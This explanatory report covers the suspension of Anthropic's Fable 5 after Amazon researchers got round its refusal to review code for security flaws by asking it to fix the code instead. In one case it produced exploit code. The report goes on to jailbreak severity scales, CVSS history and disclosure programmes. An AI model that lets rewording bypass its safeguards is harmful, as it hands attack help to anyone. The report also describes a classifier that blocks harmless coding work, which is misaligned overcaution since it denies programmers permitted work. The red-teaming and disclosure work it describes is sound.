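Officials released little about what Amazon had found. The fullest public account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic sent her the report for her opinion. According to her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. It agreed to fix the code, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

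A reasonable case for the order starts from that refusal. Anthropic had built Fable 5 to turn down the review, but a plain rewording got the model to do much of the same work. In one instance it also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic later put exploit development on its list of work that Fable 5 should block. Officials could not know how much else the trick would unlock in a model that Anthropic called the best attacker available. Other people were also likely to think of such a simple bypass within days, and a company can't take back help its model has already given.

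Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask, and that models have to answer such questions for defenders to keep up with attackers. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

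Moussouris said Anthropic wasn't paying her, though it did choose her. She described herself as the only outside expert to have read the report. That seems to conflict with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's statement to PBS that many experts who had seen it thought the government had overreacted. The same reporter pointed out that Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months over military uses of AI, so some people wondered whether the order was more about Anthropic than about jailbreaks.

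The evidence doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether the same rewording would have led Fable 5 to flaws that only Mythos can find. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on flaws that somebody had already found or planted, and these were easy enough for much weaker models. Anthropic is right that the report exposed no Mythos-level ability, but a test on such easy flaws could hardly have exposed one. Someone would have to repeat the test on code with flaws that Mythos finds and Opus misses, and the published accounts mention no such experiment.

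Applied as a general rule, the order would require safeguards that nobody can bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter by a security practitioner, agrees that a jailbreak-proof model can't exist and cites Vassilev's proof. The proof doesn't quite establish that, but the record of attacks since 2022 makes it a safe assumption. The government eventually accepted a lower standard too when it let Fable 5 return, although Anthropic still said that people would find more jailbreaks, probably including universal ones.

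### The safety margin

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The 99 per cent figure covers only Amazon's technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will block the next one.

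If Anthropic's defence is correct, the repair also makes little sense as a security measure. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws without any bypass. The new classifier also inconveniences programmers, because it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic accepts such errors deliberately. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above a threshold *t*. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, which lowers its score from *h* to *h* − *d*. The request gets through if *h* − *d* is less than *t*. If the company lowers the threshold by a margin *m*, the disguise has to satisfy

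*d* > *h* − *t* + *m*

so every point of margin is a point of extra disguise that the attacker needs. Everyone whose harmless request scores between *t* − *m* and *t* pays for it. The table uses invented numbers. Harmless security requests score 20 on average and harmful ones 80, both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and a jailbreak lowers a score by 25.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests let through without a jailbreak | Harmful requests let through with a jailbreak |
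|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 31% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 16% | 0.00003% | 0.6% |

There would be little reason to go below 50 if jailbreaks didn't exist. When attackers use them, the last step cuts the attackers' success rate by a factor of about ten, but it also blocks seven times as many harmless requests. The real trade-off in cybersecurity is probably worse, because harmless and harmful requests look more alike than they do in the example.

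Anthropic acknowledges that many users complained about Fable 5's wide margin and that it still blocks a large fraction of low-risk security work. The writer of the Resilient Cyber newsletter ran into the margin while researching his article, when he asked about the literature on jailbreaks and was moved to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since narrowed its biology classifier, which now blocks many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

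The margin also affects what a jailbreak means. Below universal jailbreaks, Anthropic distinguishes narrow ones, which unlock one specific kind of harmful help, from minor ones, which only unlock requests inside the margin. It classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. Whether or not that is right, a company that forbids more will have more jailbreaks reported against it, so counting them penalises the more cautious developer. Amazon's researchers had a refusal to bypass in Fable 5, but they would have had none in a model that reviews code for anyone who asks.

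### How software learned to grade its flaws

Software makers once faced a similar problem and settled on routines for reporting, naming and ranking flaws. After the Morris worm of 1988, the US military's research agency funded a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. It takes reports of vulnerabilities from anyone, works out which vendors they affect, helps arrange repairs and publishes advisories.

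People who found security flaws argued with vendors for years over when to publish them. Vendors often ignored private reports, so some finders posted the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which forced vendors to fix the flaws but helped attackers until they did. The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and stays silent for an agreed period, usually a few months. The flaw then becomes public even if the vendor objects. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally allows 90 days.

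CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, dates from 1999. Before then, two security products might use different names for the same flaw, so customers couldn't tell whether they were protected. An entry is a record of a flaw, not a judgment on the whole product. Vendors often request entries for flaws they found themselves, and a widely used program may get hundreds in a year without anyone proposing to withdraw it.

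Bug bounties gave people who found software flaws another reason to report them. Netscape offered the first well-known bounty, for flaws in its browser, in 1995, and Microsoft followed in 2013 with the programme that Moussouris built. Bounties let finders legally sell flaws to the vendor, though governments and brokers often pay more.

CVSS, a scoring system that appeared in 2005, rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the usual formula for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable program is

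score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*

with the result rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. *C*, *I* and *A* measure how much an attacker can read, alter or shut down, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four measure how easy the attack is. *V* is 0.85 if it works over the internet and 0.55 if the attacker needs access to the machine itself. *K* falls if the attack is complicated, *P* if the attacker needs an account, and *U* if a victim has to do something.

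A flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a machine over the internet, with no account and no action by a victim, scores 9.8. If the victim has to visit a malicious web page first, the score is 8.8. If the attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine but no help from a victim, it is 7.8. Scores of 9 and above count as critical.

The CVSS formula does not include whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Only about 6 per cent of catalogued flaws have known attacks, so a company that fixes every high-scoring flaw spends most of its effort on flaws that nobody uses. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score alone is no better than choosing at random. It also criticises the score for leaving out whether the vulnerable machine is exposed to the internet and how much the organisation depends on it.

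Other systems now fill some of these gaps. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. According to the newsletter, a company that relies on it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure called SSVC. CVSS is still useful because people need a common way to describe how bad a flaw could be.

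Grading doesn't rule out pulling a product. In January 2024, CISA gave federal agencies about 48 hours to disconnect Ivanti's remote-access devices because attackers were exploiting flaws in them and had found ways round the temporary fixes. That order is the closest software parallel to the suspension of Fable 5. CISA issued it in response to actual break-ins, and it applied only to the government's own networks.

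### Two scales for jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own in November. The two are so similar that Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, suspects Anthropic contributed to both.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework |
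|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains over existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many tasks the jailbreak works on | Breadth | Capability scope |
| How easily someone who has it can use it | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment |
| How easily someone can find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Result | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

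Anthropic adds the scores for the four factors to reach a level, and intends each level to be several times worse than the one below. Adding scores on such a scale resembles adding logarithms, which is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities:

log(*abcd*) = log *a* + log *b* + log *c* + log *d*

The total therefore roughly tracks the attacker's gain multiplied by the number of tasks and by how easily people can find and use the technique, which is a crude estimate of expected harm. But with plain addition, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing could still earn points for being simple and well known. Anthropic prevents this by stopping the scoring when capability gain is zero and rating the jailbreak CJS-0.

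Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the company can't repair the weakness soon. Anthropic promises to start work on preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid.

The scale compares a jailbroken model with the other tools available at the time. So in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that made a model find the flaw gets a higher rating in December 2021 than it does today, when it gets CJS-0.

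If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass would also rate CJS-0, because every weaker model Anthropic tried could do the same work. Anthropic wrote the scale after the suspension, and the incident had cost it nearly three weeks of sales, so the bottom ranking is unsurprising. Still, the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an attacker gains little from tricking one model into work that another does on request.

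However, because the comparison moves, a jailbreak's rating falls when another company releases a strong model with weak safeguards, since the jailbreak then gains an attacker less. Every company could truthfully report that its jailbreaks were minor while the public became less safe. A scale like this can help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it can't measure the total risk from all the models on sale.

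The Forum uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals can already buy this attack, so a jailbreak that produces only an ordinary version of it scores zero for capability gain. Kumari, in *Explained*, notes that the Forum calls its framework an initial release and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on it before then.

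Resilient Cyber expects these scales to repeat the main fault of CVSS by leaving out context. Jailbreaking a shop's chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that can change a company's live systems, even if the prompt is identical. The newsletter also prefers that an independent body own the standard, since AI companies would otherwise grade flaws in their own products. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its web security guidance, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

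Some scales measure something else entirely. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak as

10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*F*)

where *V* and *M* are the shares of vendors and models it works on, *S* is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers. A technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with a fidelity of 80 per cent, scores 6.95. Because nothing in the formula stands for the harm an answer could do, the score is a better guide to how general a technique is than to how dangerous it is.

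Neither Anthropic's scale nor the Forum's covers biological weapons, where a single jailbreak matters most. People tolerated known flaws in software because the losses were mostly small and reversible. A universal jailbreak that helps a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen could justify suspending a model immediately, but officials would still need to ask how much the jailbreak helps and how long the repair will take.

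### Who gets to hear about a jailbreak

A severity scale is of little use if jailbreaks go unreported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks, and that to report a weapons-related one, a researcher first had to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe way to report what they found. Posting the jailbreak publicly would give it to criminals, and even testing for dangerous answers breaks the companies' terms of use.

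The agreements have a legitimate purpose, because publishing a jailbreak before the weakness is repaired could do serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the silence is permanent and that a participant may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and inform governments and other affected developers straight away. Full publication, the usual last step in disclosing software flaws, suits jailbreaks less well, because a technique that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model.

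Companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and a universal jailbreak embarrasses a developer that boasts of its testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. They suggest that liability may make matters worse, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues. That would explain some of the silence they describe, though they have no direct evidence of it.

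Google's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. The company argues that bounties are the wrong tool because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and points users to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement.

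Google's argument is reasonable for the model itself, since retraining is slow and unreliable, but much weaker for classifiers outside the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Anthropic trained and deployed its defence against Amazon's technique in under three weeks.

Pressure seems to help. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can join without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants can tell other companies about the same jailbreak and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, and Anthropic did not loosen its rules for weapons-related jailbreaks.

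Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose replacing separate company programmes with an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long repairs took. Gleave's organisation tests models for several of these developers, so he knows the problem well but also has a stake in the solution. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an early version of part of this system. The free tool sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC but can't require developers to respond.
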